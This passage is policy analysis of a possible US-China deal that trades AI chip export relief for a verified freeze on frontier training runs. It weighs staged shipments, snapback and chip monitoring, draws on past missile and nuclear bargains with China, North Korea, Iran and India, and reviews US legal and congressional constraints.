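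The United States would lose little from Stage 2 if it detected cheating quickly. Each day, rented chips equal to half of China's own stock would do as much work as China's chips do in half a day. If Beijing began a forbidden run of 10^28 operations and Washington cut off the rented chips after 60 days, China would finish in 259 days instead of the 289 it would need with its own chips alone. The operators renting out the chips would have to cooperate. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia plans to apply the November remote-access rule worldwide. That would make it easier to check how the operators' customers use the chips.

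Stage 3 is different because Washington could not recover the chips it had shipped. After a year China would have 400,000 more chips, and if it expelled the inspectors and removed the link limits, its run would take 207 days. Snapback would stop the next shipment but would not restore the 82 days already lost. With instalments of 50,000, the loss after a year would be 48 days. Washington should therefore set the size of each shipment according to how long it expects a breach to go unnoticed.

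Beijing would also have to bring the H200s already waiting in Hong Kong under the agreement, because it could otherwise release them to uninspected sites. They equal six quarters of stage 3 shipments. Beijing has been limiting H200 imports, so stage 3 would appeal to it mainly as the route to stage 4.

Stage 4 would come too late to give Beijing some of what it wants now. It might also need Congress to act. The AI Overwatch Act, which is in the same defence bill, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The ban could end by the third year if Congress did not extend it.

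Negotiators would have to decide what counts as a breach. A server missing from a registry might delay one shipment, while a hidden cluster should end the relief schedule. They would also have to decide who could trigger the return of controls. If both governments had to agree, the accused government would block it, but if either could act alone, Washington might cut off relief in a quarrel about tariffs. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran avoided the first problem by denying the accused country a veto.

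Snapback would also protect only one side. If American companies broke the freeze, a return to the old controls would punish China. Beijing could restore its rare-earth restrictions and resume training, but it would be months behind. The governments might instead store some of the promised chips in a third country and release them to China if inspectors proved an American breach. With 600,000 extra chips, China's training run would take 181 days instead of 289. An American run would still be far shorter, at 26 days, but the reserve would make cheating somewhat less attractive to Washington.

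### Would Beijing accept monitored chips?

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20. It cited calls by American lawmakers to put location features in exported chips, and the Chip Security Act had been before Congress since May. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, but Chinese state media kept warning against them.

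Two weeks later, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The devices were meant to catch smugglers, and Nvidia had not designed them into its chips. But the news is unlikely to have reassured an official who had just been told that American chips carried no hidden trackers.

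The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American supporter of the Chip Security Act, rejects the charge that the act would create a backdoor. It argues that companies, not the government, would hold the location data, and would notify authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It contrasts this with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that had a government backdoor. The distinction matters less to Beijing, because the companies are American and would report to Washington.

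Beijing has practical reasons to object even to a mechanism with no hidden functions. Location data could reveal where it keeps computers for military or intelligence work, and if chips ran on an allowance that Washington had to renew, Washington could disable them by refusing. Beijing would probably resist the allowance most, because China would lose the main advantage of owning chips over renting them while its companies still wrote their software for Nvidia.

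Some arrangements would be easier to accept. Chinese engineers could install and examine the slow links themselves, because the links need no secret function in the chip. Guarantee processors could use an open design, as recommended by some engineers whose proposals Ansari reviews, and each government could take random samples apart to check that the factory had followed the design. The first inspected sites could be in Hong Kong, where Beijing has already made companies keep most of their H200s.

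Monitoring features built into American chips would not cover Huawei's chips. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that Chinese-made chips provide about half the compute inside China, so a freeze that monitored only imported chips would miss that half. To cover it, Beijing would have to admit inspectors to the sites that use Chinese-made chips or build monitors into the chips themselves. If it built monitors, Washington would have to rely on a rival's device, just as China worries about relying on American ones.

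### What Washington would have to accept

Beijing could reasonably ask for the same access to American data centres. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, and their draft treaty gives inspectors continuing physical access in both countries. Chinese inspectors would work in buildings that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use, close to models that American agencies accuse Chinese developers of copying. Nvidia's software could not replace the inspectors, because Google and Amazon make their own chips and Beijing would have little reason to trust data that an American company collected about American sites.

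The American count would also have to be more accurate than the Chinese one. If inspectors missed 5% of the chips in each country, that would leave 50,000 uncounted in China and, assuming 11 million American chips as before, 550,000 in the United States. The uncounted Chinese chips would take almost 16 years to complete a run of 10^28 operations, and the American ones about 17 months. Beijing would therefore have a good argument for stricter inspection in the United States than in China, and American companies and the Pentagon would probably fight such inspection harder than any sale of chips.

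## What happened when export relief was traded for restraint in missile and nuclear programmes?

The United States has traded export relief for restraint before, with China over missiles and with North Korea, Iran and India over nuclear technology. The bargains with China, North Korea and Iran broke down. The agreement with India, which required the least restraint, is still in force.

### China: satellite launches for a missile pledge

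In the 1990s American satellite makers wanted to use China's Long March rockets, and every launch needed Washington's permission. US officials used that permission to press China to join the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal arrangement dating from 1987. Its members limit exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and of the parts for them. China had already promised to follow its guidelines in the early 1990s and again in 1994. Each time, Washington lifted sanctions over missile technology sent to Pakistan.

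In March 1998 the Clinton administration offered China a larger exchange. *U.S. Renews Effort to Bring China into Missile Control Regime* (Diamond, 1998) described the terms from a leaked memo. China would stop exporting technology on the regime's list to non-members and end all help to Iran's ground-to-ground missile programmes. In return, Washington would support Chinese membership of the regime, allow more satellite launches, each worth $40 million to $100 million, and stop requiring a separate presidential waiver for each satellite. Congress had imposed that requirement after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989.

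Beijing refused. *House Seeks to Limit Space Cooperation with China* (Diamond, 1998) cites a US official who said China still saw political value in its missile trade and objected to suppliers' cartels. Chinese officials also complained that the United States sold missiles and long-range fighter-bombers to whichever countries it liked.

Many members of Congress opposed the offer because they thought launches were helping Chinese missiles. The boosters of the Long March rockets were versions of China's intercontinental missiles, and American companies had helped to review failed launches. *China* (Kan, 2003), a report for Congress on satellite exports, reproduces a CIA comparison of 11 kinds of technology. Six were the same in rockets and missiles, four were similar, and only the warhead was unique to missiles. Experts disagreed about the harm. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded US forces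 in the Pacific, thought Chinese missiles had improved "only incrementally", while the former defence official Henry Sokolski believed every satellite transfer had helped them. Loral, Hughes and Lockheed Martin later settled charges over the reviews for a combined $65 million.

The administration stopped processing launch applications in February 2000 to increase the pressure, and in November it made a smaller exchange. China's foreign ministry promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and to publish a list of controlled exports. Less than an hour later, Washington announced that it was waiving sanctions for past Chinese help to Pakistan and Iran, according to *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000). The State Department (2000) also said it would resume "processing of licenses" for launches,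 which did not necessarily mean approving them, as Kan (2015) notes in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*.

The exchange did not include inspections, so the United States relied on its own intelligence. By the summer of 2001 it was protesting that Chinese companies were still sending missile parts to Pakistan. The two governments disagreed over contracts signed before the pledge, which US officials wanted China to stop honouring. China insisted that it was keeping its word and called one newspaper report of the shipments a fabrication.

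On 1 September 2001 the Bush administration imposed two years of sanctions on one company, China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation. Kan explains that this ended satellite exports to the whole country because US law applied the ban to all Chinese government work on missiles, electronics, space systems and military aircraft, and the State Department counted satellites as missile technology. *U.S., China Make No Progress in Missile Talks* (Arms Control Today, 2001) reported that Washington had not approved any satellites under the deal when the two governments met that October.

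China published its control list in August 2002, 21 months after promising it "at an early date", and applied to join the MTCR in 2004. The members did not accept it. Congress kept its ban on satellite transfers. Two decades after the pledge, the United States was still imposing sanctions on Chinese suppliers to Pakistan's missile programme (RFE/RL, *U.S. Imposes Sanctions On Chinese Suppliers To Pakistan's Ballistic Missile Program*).

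China seems to have kept the more precise promises better. US officials agreed in 1998 that it had sold no complete missiles or major subsystems since its 1994 pledge, though it reportedly went on selling components. This evidence is not conclusive, because in November 2000 Washington found that Chinese firms had also helped Pakistan with complete systems, but did not say when. China lost its commercial launch business because the US denied it satellites to launch, but its rocket programme continued, and by October 2003 it had reported 28 successful launches in a row.

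### North Korea: a monitored freeze and a late reward

Under the Agreed Framework, signed in Geneva in October 1994, North Korea froze its small reactor and its plutonium-separation plant at Yongbyon and stopped building two larger reactors. By American estimates, the larger reactors could have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze and the storage of about 8,000 used fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for several bombs.

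The United States agreed to arrange the supply of two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003. Until they were ready, it would arrange deliveries of 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. It also promised to reduce barriers to trade and investment within three months.

North Korea had to freeze its nuclear work within a month, but most of its reward, the reactors, would take about a decade. It could also postpone its hardest obligations. It did not have to let inspectors investigate its past plutonium production until much of the reactor project was complete, or dismantle the old plants until the project was finished.

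The reward was then delayed further. Republicans, many of whom disliked the deal, won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and fuel oil often arrived late because money was short. Washington eased its sanctions only slightly in 1995 and not broadly until 2000. Builders poured the first concrete for the reactors in August 2002, when one of them should have been almost ready.

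In October 2002 US officials accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. The Agreed Framework froze named plutonium sites and dealt with enrichment only through North Korea's commitment to an earlier agreement with South Korea. Inspectors at Yongbyon had no way to find enrichment equipment elsewhere. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of the year. It restarted the reactor within two months and separated the plutonium in the stored fuel rods during 2003. In October 2006 it tested a bomb.

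The Agreed Framework stopped plutonium production for eight years, which is more than any later agreement with North Korea achieved. But the fuel rods and the plants stayed in the country, so North Korea could resume production quickly.

A much smaller deal failed within weeks. On 29 February 2012 North Korea announced a halt to nuclear tests, long-range missile tests and enrichment at Yongbyon, and the United States promised food aid. The published statements did not mention satellite launches. As Kan recounts, North Korea announced a satellite launch 16 days later, and the rocket failed in April. The United States regarded the launch as a breach and withheld the food.

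### Iran: small instalments, then a large deal

By 2013 Iran could enrich uranium to nearly 20% and, by American estimates, was two or three months from having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. The United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China (the E3+3) agreed an interim deal with Iran that November. Under the *Joint Plan of Action* (E3+3 and Iran, 2013), Iran would stop enriching above 5%, dilute or convert its stock of 20% uranium, add no centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and make no further progress on its Arak reactor. IAEA inspectors got daily access to the two enrichment plants and managed access to the workshops that made centrifuges. The first step lasted six months, and the parties could renew it only if all of them agreed.

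In return, the six governments eased a small part of the sanctions. The White House's *First Step Understandings Regarding the Islamic Republic of Iran's Nuclear Program* (2013) put the relief at about $7 billion, compared with roughly $100 billion of Iranian foreign reserves, most of which stayed out of Iran's reach. Iran would receive $4.2 billion (60%) of the relief in instalments as it met its commitments. Washington also promised no new nuclear sanctions while Iran complied, which gave up no existing leverage.

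The interim deal held for about two years, until a larger one replaced it. Both sides had to act quickly, inspectors could see the most important sites, and each side could recover most of what it had given up. The deal's main weakness was that it let Iran continue its existing research programme. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran kept testing several advanced centrifuges during 2014 and 2015.

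Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of July 2015, Iran had to cut back its nuclear programme before it received the main sanctions relief. It removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of the Arak reactor with concrete. UN Security Council *Resolution 2231* (2015) ended earlier UN sanctions only when the Council received the IAEA's report that Iran had completed these steps. The report arrived in January 2016, and the United States and the European Union lifted their main nuclear sanctions the same day. American officials estimated that Iran would then need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb.

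If Iran breached the deal, the old UN sanctions could return through a procedure called snapback. A complaint first went through a dispute process lasting up to 35 days. If that did not settle it, the complaining country could notify the Security Council, which then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the relief. If any permanent member vetoed that resolution, the old sanctions would return. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to stop the old sanctions from returning, although they could still veto new ones.

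In May 2018 Trump withdrew from the agreement and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that the limits would expire and did not cover missiles. Iran stayed within them for another year, then started to exceed them. Britain, France and Germany (E3, 2025) said in a statement at the UN that Iran had deliberately stopped performing almost all its commitments since 2019. From 2021 Iran enriched uranium to 60%, helped by the advanced centrifuges it had continued to develop. In 2024 US officials estimated that it could produce enough material for a bomb in one or two weeks.

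The first attempt to use snapback showed a gap in its design. In August 2020 the United States asked the Security Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran that would expire in October, and almost no member agreed. Six days later it invoked snapback (Just Security, 2020), claiming in a letter that leaving the JCPOA had not affected its right to do so (UN Security Council, 2020). The agreement had no withdrawal clause, and the resolution did not address governments that stopped carrying out their own commitments (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Program and U.N. Sanctions Reimposition*, 2025). Most of the Council ignored the American claim.

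Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. The three European governments invoked snapback in August, and UN sanctions returned a month later. Iran denied that the old resolutions had any legal force (*Statement by the Foreign Ministry of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025), and China and Russia took the same view. Iran also decided to suspend its latest arrangement with the IAEA (*Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, Arms Control Today, 2025), so the return of sanctions reduced what inspectors could see.

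The American attempt came 59 days before the arms embargo was due to end, and the European one came 51 days before the whole resolution, including snapback, was due to lapse. As an expiry date approached, governments that doubted Iran had more and more reason to use the penalty while it still existed.

### India: relief without a cap

Nuclear suppliers began to cut India off after 1974, when it exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. From 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, barred most sales to countries other than the five recognised nuclear powers if they kept any nuclear site closed to inspectors. India would not open its weapons sites, so it could not freely buy foreign reactors or uranium.

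In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to change that. India would separate its civilian and military plants, open the civilian ones to the IAEA, tighten its export controls and continue the moratorium on nuclear tests it had declared in 1998. It classed 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, as civilian and promised to put them under inspection by 2014. It kept the other eight and its fast breeder reactors closed to inspectors, and kept the right to decide how to class new reactors.

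The relief came in stages over the next three years. Congress changed US law in December 2006, the IAEA's board approved the inspection agreement in August 2008, the suppliers' group waived its rule in September, and Congress approved the final US-India agreement in October. India therefore had to accept inspections before it could buy fuel, although some reactors came under inspection years later.

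India accepted no limit on bomb material or warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated its arsenal at 60 to 70 warheads in 2009 and about 180 in January 2025. Critics had warned that imported uranium for civilian reactors would leave more of India's own scarce uranium for weapons. The growth is consistent with that warning, but India might have built as many warheads without the deal.

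The agreement has lasted mainly because India gave up little, but also because the two governments wanted closer ties, partly to balance China. The one act that would clearly end the relief under US law is a nuclear test. Seismometers in other countries would detect a test, so nobody needs to inspect Indian military sites to know whether India has kept its promise not to test.

### What carries over to chips

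Negotiators would have to decide how a freeze treated work already under way. Besides its missile contracts, China signed a contract for a second reactor at Chashma in Pakistan in May 2004, just before the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided on China's membership, which kept the project outside the group's inspection rule. Under a freeze, a developer could say that a training run had begun before signature, or that its chips came from earlier orders. The agreement would need a cut-off date and a list of runs in progress. It would also need to say whether further training of an existing model counted. Otherwise it could fail as the 2012 deal with North Korea did, when the two sides disagreed over whether a satellite launch broke the moratorium on missile tests.

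The interim deal with Iran is the best model for the order of steps in a chip deal. It released money in small instalments, and inspectors were at work when the first arrived, much as the staged schedule for chips would require. Iran's research exemption shows a risk in that schedule. Better training methods developed during a freeze would speed up a breakout, just as better centrifuges let Iran enrich faster after 2019.

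The JCPOA's timetable would be too slow for AI. Its dispute procedure and Security Council vote could take 65 days. In the earlier breakout example, a China with 3 million H100-equivalents needed 96 days for the forbidden run, so even if someone complained on the day it began, the process could end only 31 days before the run did. Washington could restore its own licence rules much faster, but Japan and the Netherlands control part of the equipment trade and would also have to act. If a chip agreement needs a dispute procedure, it should suspend further deliveries while the dispute continues.

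Iran and North Korea differ most from China in bargaining power. Neither could do much damage to the American economy, so Washington could keep most sanctions in place and wait. The White House estimated that oil sanctions alone would cost Iran about $30 billion in six months, more than four times the value of the relief. China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, as it did in 2025, and it has its own chip industry. China's rocket programme is therefore the better guide. Washington took away a valuable line of business, and China kept improving its rockets anyway.

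A freeze would also stop AI developers in both countries, whereas Iran and North Korea stopped work that the United States continued. China complained in 1998 that Washington wanted the same one-sided restraint from it. Under a freeze, Beijing would benefit from the American halt before it received any chips. That makes the exchange fairer than the earlier ones, but American companies and members of Congress would have much more to lose.

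The relief itself is also different, because chips are general-purpose goods that can directly serve the activity a freeze would restrict:

| Exchange | What Washington eased or supplied | Could it help the restricted programme? | What Washington could withhold after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2000 | Processing of launch licences, and past sanctions | Yes, through rocket know-how | Every future launch |
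| North Korea, 1994 | Fuel oil, two reactors and some trade | Only a little | Future oil and unfinished reactors |
| Iran, 2013 and 2015 | Access to its own money, and trade | Indirectly, by adding to its budget | Future trade, but not money already paid |
| India, 2008 | Civilian reactors and uranium | Indirectly, by freeing domestic uranium | Future supplies |
| Chips for a freeze | Chips, memory, machines or rented access | Yes, because the same chips run and train models | Future shipments, servicing and rented access |

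The light-water reactors offered to North Korea were an early attempt to choose a reward better suited to civilian use than to making weapons. Chip clusters with slow outside links apply the same idea, since they can serve customers but train models badly. India's experience suggests a limit to this approach, because imported chips could free Chinese-made ones for forbidden training, as imported uranium may have freed India's own for weapons.

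Chips would also be harder to monitor than nuclear plants. Iran enriched uranium at two main sites, and inspectors could measure the enrichment level by taking a sample from a pipe. China's chips are spread among many companies and data centres, and a finished training run leaves no comparable trace in the hardware.

Companies would probably press for relief whether or not Beijing showed restraint. Kan notes that US aerospace executives, including the chief executive of Hughes, lobbied in 1993 and 1994 against the sanctions that barred satellite exports. Nvidia has a far larger business at stake. Civilian demand for satellites gave Washington something to trade, but also gave American sellers a reason to want the licences approved before China had done anything in return.

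## Could a US president deliver the relief, and would Beijing trust it?

Congress had a large say in the earlier bargains. It kept American satellites off Chinese rockets after Beijing's missile pledge and changed US law so that India could buy reactors. A president who wanted to trade chip controls for a freeze would start with more freedom, because the executive branch wrote nearly all of the controls and can rewrite them. Three bills that Congress may pass before the end of 2026 would remove much of that freedom.

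### What a president can ease without Congress

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the president to control exports but leaves most of the detail to the executive branch. Under *Authority of the President*, a section of the act in the U.S. Code, he "shall control" exports, re-exports and transfers of items under US jurisdiction, using regulations, lists of goods and lists of foreign persons. The section doesn't name any chips or machines. The Commerce secretary carries out the act for him, which is how the H20 and then the H200 became legal to sell to China without a vote in Congress.

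Under the section, the president must also maintain American leadership in science and manufacturing, and protect technology from countries that may threaten national security. Opponents of relief could argue that Blackwell licences would break both duties. But the wording is broad, and an administration could reply, as Lutnick did about the H20, that selling chips keeps Chinese developers tied to American technology.

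Under current law, the executive could on its own ease every control in the table. The pending bills would limit what it could do if passed, and so would foreign governments.

| Control | What the pending bills would change | Governments abroad that also have a say |
|---|---|---|
| H200-class chips | Unclear; an early version of one bill would have revoked existing licences | None for direct American sales |
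| Blackwell-class chips | No sales to China for at least 18 months | None for direct American sales |
| Rented compute | Limits on Chinese access would become law | Countries that host the data centres could add rules |
| High-bandwidth memory | The law might presume refusal for Huawei's plants | South Korea could set its own limits |
| Chipmaking equipment | The president could no longer lift the main controls | The Netherlands and Japan |
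| Entity List status of China's main chipmakers | The law would name the companies | Taiwan, which lists Huawei and SMIC itself |

### What the allies would have to do

The act requires the president to seek matching controls from other governments. Those governments cannot veto Washington's decision to lift its own controls, but they decide what their own companies may sell. If Washington lifted its objection to ASML's most advanced lithography machines, each sale would still need a Dutch license, and Japan has the same power over Nikon and Tokyo Electron. Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own control list in 2025, so TSMC could not start making Huawei's chips with American permission alone.

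The Dutch would probably welcome relief. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, and the Dutch government has lobbied against the MATCH Act, which would tighten equipment controls. On 30 November Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report. Maros Sefcovic, the EU's trade commissioner, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Xinhua is a Chinese state agency and has reason to stress the dispute, but Sefcovic's objection to new American demands would not apply to looser controls.

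The allies would be a bigger problem if China broke the freeze and Washington wanted to restore its controls. By then, Dutch and Japanese companies would have new Chinese orders, which their governments would have to make them cancel. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) argued that earlier administrations had spent much political capital persuading allies to bear the cost of controls and Beijing's anger. Having licensed the H20 for a share of the revenue, Washington would struggle to persuade them again on security grounds. An agreement that eased equipment controls would therefore need the Dutch and Japanese to commit in advance to reimposing them after a breach.

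### The three bills in the defence package

Congress is attaching the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three acts needed on 3 December, according to Eastland. Her sources expected the final text within days. Both chambers still have to pass the bill and Trump has to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. When Trump vetoed that year's bill in December 2020, Congress overrode him.

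The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an early version of the AI Overwatch bill 42–2 in January. MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips* describes a 30-day review of licences, during which Congress could block a sale by joint resolution. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, modelled the review on the one for major arms sales, and that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed it. A president could still have allowed a sale by vetoing the resolution.

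The version now in the defence bill would constrain him more, because it bans Blackwell-class sales outright for at least 18 months. If it became law in December, the ban would last until about June 2028. Trump has spoken of allowing Blackwell sales in two or three years, which would be November 2028 at the earliest. The ban would therefore not affect his stated plan, but it would stop him from offering Blackwells to Beijing in 2027. The bill also restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. That would give the November rule a firmer legal basis, and a president could no longer lift the restrictions as a concession by repealing the rule.

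**MATCH.** This bill would do most to limit relief. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that it would turn the existing equipment controls into law, so that no later administration could lift them on its own. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two further restrictions in the April version:

- Nobody could sell immersion lithography tools to any buyer in China, whatever the buyer made with them.
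- SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei would face a presumption of denial for equipment, parts and technical support. A subsidiary created later would fall under the same restriction automatically.

ChinaTalk lists only SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, so the versions may differ. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) gives officials 60 days to list the equipment and plants concerned, and orders them to start pressing allies immediately for country-wide controls. A June amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) allows 90 days, then requires a new review every year for five years, which would cover most of the next presidential term.

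Allies would have 150 days to match the American controls before Washington applied its own rules to their companies. If Trump signed the bill at the end of December, that deadline would fall between late May and late August 2027, depending on when the 150 days begin and which version of the bill passes. A president who had promised Beijing in the spring to add no chip controls would then have to break either the promise or the law. Such a promise is the easiest concession for Washington to make, but it may be able to offer it for only a few more weeks.

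*Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, mentions a national security waiver that gives more time for talks with allies. If the final text keeps the waiver, a president might be able to use it to postpone the new controls while negotiating a freeze.

**Chip Security.** The requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring could help the two sides reach a deal, because conditional sales need some way to confirm where the chips are. Beijing would be more likely to accept monitoring under a joint agreement than under a US law.

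A president who disliked the new laws might not enforce them. In 2025 Trump repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app. Chip companies that relied on such an instruction would take a large risk, since a later administration could prosecute them for sales made in the meantime.

### What changes in January 2027

Republicans already supported all three bills before the Democrats won the election, but in January Trump will lose friendly leadership in Congress. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, but the White House and Nvidia got it removed from the defence bill. Democratic leaders would have little reason to remove such a measure for him.

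Several Senate Democrats want tighter controls. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, appeared with Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim to press Trump over his September meeting with Xi. Schumer and Kim sponsor the Senate version of the MATCH Act, and Warren backs all three bills. She is the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, and would be in line to chair it if Democrats won the Senate.

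The new majority could hold hearings on any licence and put restrictions into spending bills. It could also revive the SAFE Chips Act, a bipartisan proposal to keep existing restrictions in place for more than two years, past the end of Trump's term. It could not easily override a Trump veto, which takes two-thirds of both chambers. Guo Shan, the Hutong Research economist, told CNA that Trump has had less room since the midterms to deliver what he promises. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects a more "tit-for-tat" relationship once the new Congress meets.

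The election's effect on a freeze is less clear. Some Democrats, such as Yassamin Ansari, want a pause in advanced AI development, but the party's leaders on export controls want fewer chips to reach China. A president who agreed to ease those controls might lose Democrats who would otherwise vote for a freeze.

### Treasury, Commerce and the diversion case

On 13 November Bessent criticised the Commerce Department on television. Catalini and Rugaber (2026), in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, report that he said Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. He said Commerce "has the pen" and that reporters should ask it about the delay. On 12 November the New York Times had reported that Lutnick resisted tighter limits on Nvidia's more advanced chips.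 Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List later that month. Megaspeed says it takes its obligations under US export law seriously.

The dispute matters to a bargain because Bessent runs the talks with He Lifeng, but Lutnick's department issues the licences. Bessent could promise 100,000 H200s a quarter and then depend on Lutnick to approve them. The president can settle their disagreements, and Commerce did issue the November rule at the direction of Treasury and the National Security Council. But he would have to keep settling them for years, since staged relief needs new licences every few months.

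Bessent added to the confusion about American policy by saying Trump had made clear that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100, although Trump had approved sales of the H200. Bessent may have misspoken. When asked on 16 November about divisions over how hard to press Beijing, Trump said "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there". Commerce released the remote-access rule the same day.

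The diversion allegations have made concessions harder by weakening Nvidia, their main American supporter. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and returned 11 days later with Trump's help. Nvidia, which had defeated the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, then failed to stop three stricter bills. People would now ask whether any new licence was meant to help Nvidia or to secure restraint from China. A written agreement, with the Chinese commitments published beside the licences, would make the purpose clearer than another announcement like the one for the H200.

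### Why Beijing would doubt an American promise

Guo described this problem from China's side, remarking that Beijing does not know whom it can talk to. The Straits Times quotes Zhou Mi, the commerce ministry researcher, saying more politely that American agencies have "different practices". James Chen of Tamkang University in Taipei thinks the chip dispute looks more like a power struggle inside Washington than a confrontation between the two countries.

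Beijing has so far relied on Trump. Chim Lee told CNA that China sees him as a check on harder-line officials. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, called Huang's return a "huge victory" for China because it showed that Trump believes in technology exports whatever others want. Trump's support for exports is a reason to expect licences while he is in office, but it gives Beijing no assurance about his successor. It gives little assurance even about Trump, who has also said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwells.

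The H20 reversals of 2025 are the clearest warning that Beijing might not trust such relief. Chatham House found them contradictory, because if the chip was a serious security risk, Washington should have kept blocking it, and a 15% levy did nothing to reduce the risk. Beijing could conclude that Washington will drop its security objections for enough money and raise them again when the politics change.

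### Why Washington would doubt a Chinese promise

The Business Times' *The tough AI questions looming over the Trump-Xi summit* lists smuggling, rented chips and distillation among American suspicions about what Chinese companies have already done. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using others remotely through Thailand. Beijing disputed the accusation, and Moonshot did not respond. At least seven university laboratories that support the Chinese armed forces have tried to get advanced Nvidia chips.

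These cases are better evidence of demand for chips than of whether China keeps its agreements. Beijing never promised to enforce American export law, and renting chips abroad was lawful until November. China's record on trade promises is more relevant, and it is mixed. Before the November summit, American officials complained that China had not fully honoured its pledges to buy farm goods. Guo says China has been buying more but wants lower tariffs on its consumer goods before it commits to further purchases. A few days after the summit, a Chinese airline ordered 50 Boeing jets, which helped meet a pledge from May.

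China seems to fulfil such promises gradually and adjust the pace to what it gets in return. That may be tolerable for soybeans, but a country that froze only 80% of its chips could use the other 20% for a forbidden training run. American negotiators would also have to trust a government that has no independent courts or legislature to expose a breach. However, Xi can order companies to comply without anyone's approval. Analysts also widely expect him to win a fourth term in 2027, so he would probably still be in office when Trump's successor decided whether to keep the bargain.

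### What would survive a change of president

Trump's term ends in January 2029. If a freeze began in early 2027 and followed the staged schedule described earlier, the licences for newer chips and machine servicing, the relief Beijing wants most, would be due just as the next president took office.

An executive order or a Commerce rule would give Beijing almost no protection, because a new president could cancel either within days. A political agreement between governments is not much stronger. Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

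A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so ratifying one would show that the bargain had support in both parties. A later president could still withdraw, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. But a treaty would give Beijing warning of a withdrawal and make one politically harder.

A statute is harder to undo than an order, a political agreement or a treaty, because repealing it takes a vote of both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. India's relief rests on American legislation and has lasted through four changes of president. But that legislation mostly removed obstacles to trade, and a similar law allowing chip sales to China would still let the next president refuse licences under the 2018 act. To protect the relief, Congress would have to forbid new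 controls for as long as China kept to the freeze. Congress is about to pass the MATCH Act, so it is very unlikely to do that.

American law can therefore make the controls last much more easily than it can make the relief last. The most Beijing could realistically ask of Congress is an exception to the new bills for sales made under a verified freeze. No version of the bills is known to contain one, and the new majority would have to vote for it.

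Even an ordinary Commerce licence, the weakest of these legal instruments, could give Beijing a benefit that outlasts the president's time in office, because chips already delivered don't depend on American law.

Beijing's other protection is its ability to retaliate. Chinese export curbs helped force Washington to back down in 2025, and China still produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium. The threat of new curbs would work on any president who needed the metal. It will weaken as the United States finds other suppliers, and from January 2027 procurement rules are due to bar American defence contractors from buying a range of materials made in China. The longer a freeze lasted, the less Beijing could rely on this threat to hold Washington to its promises.
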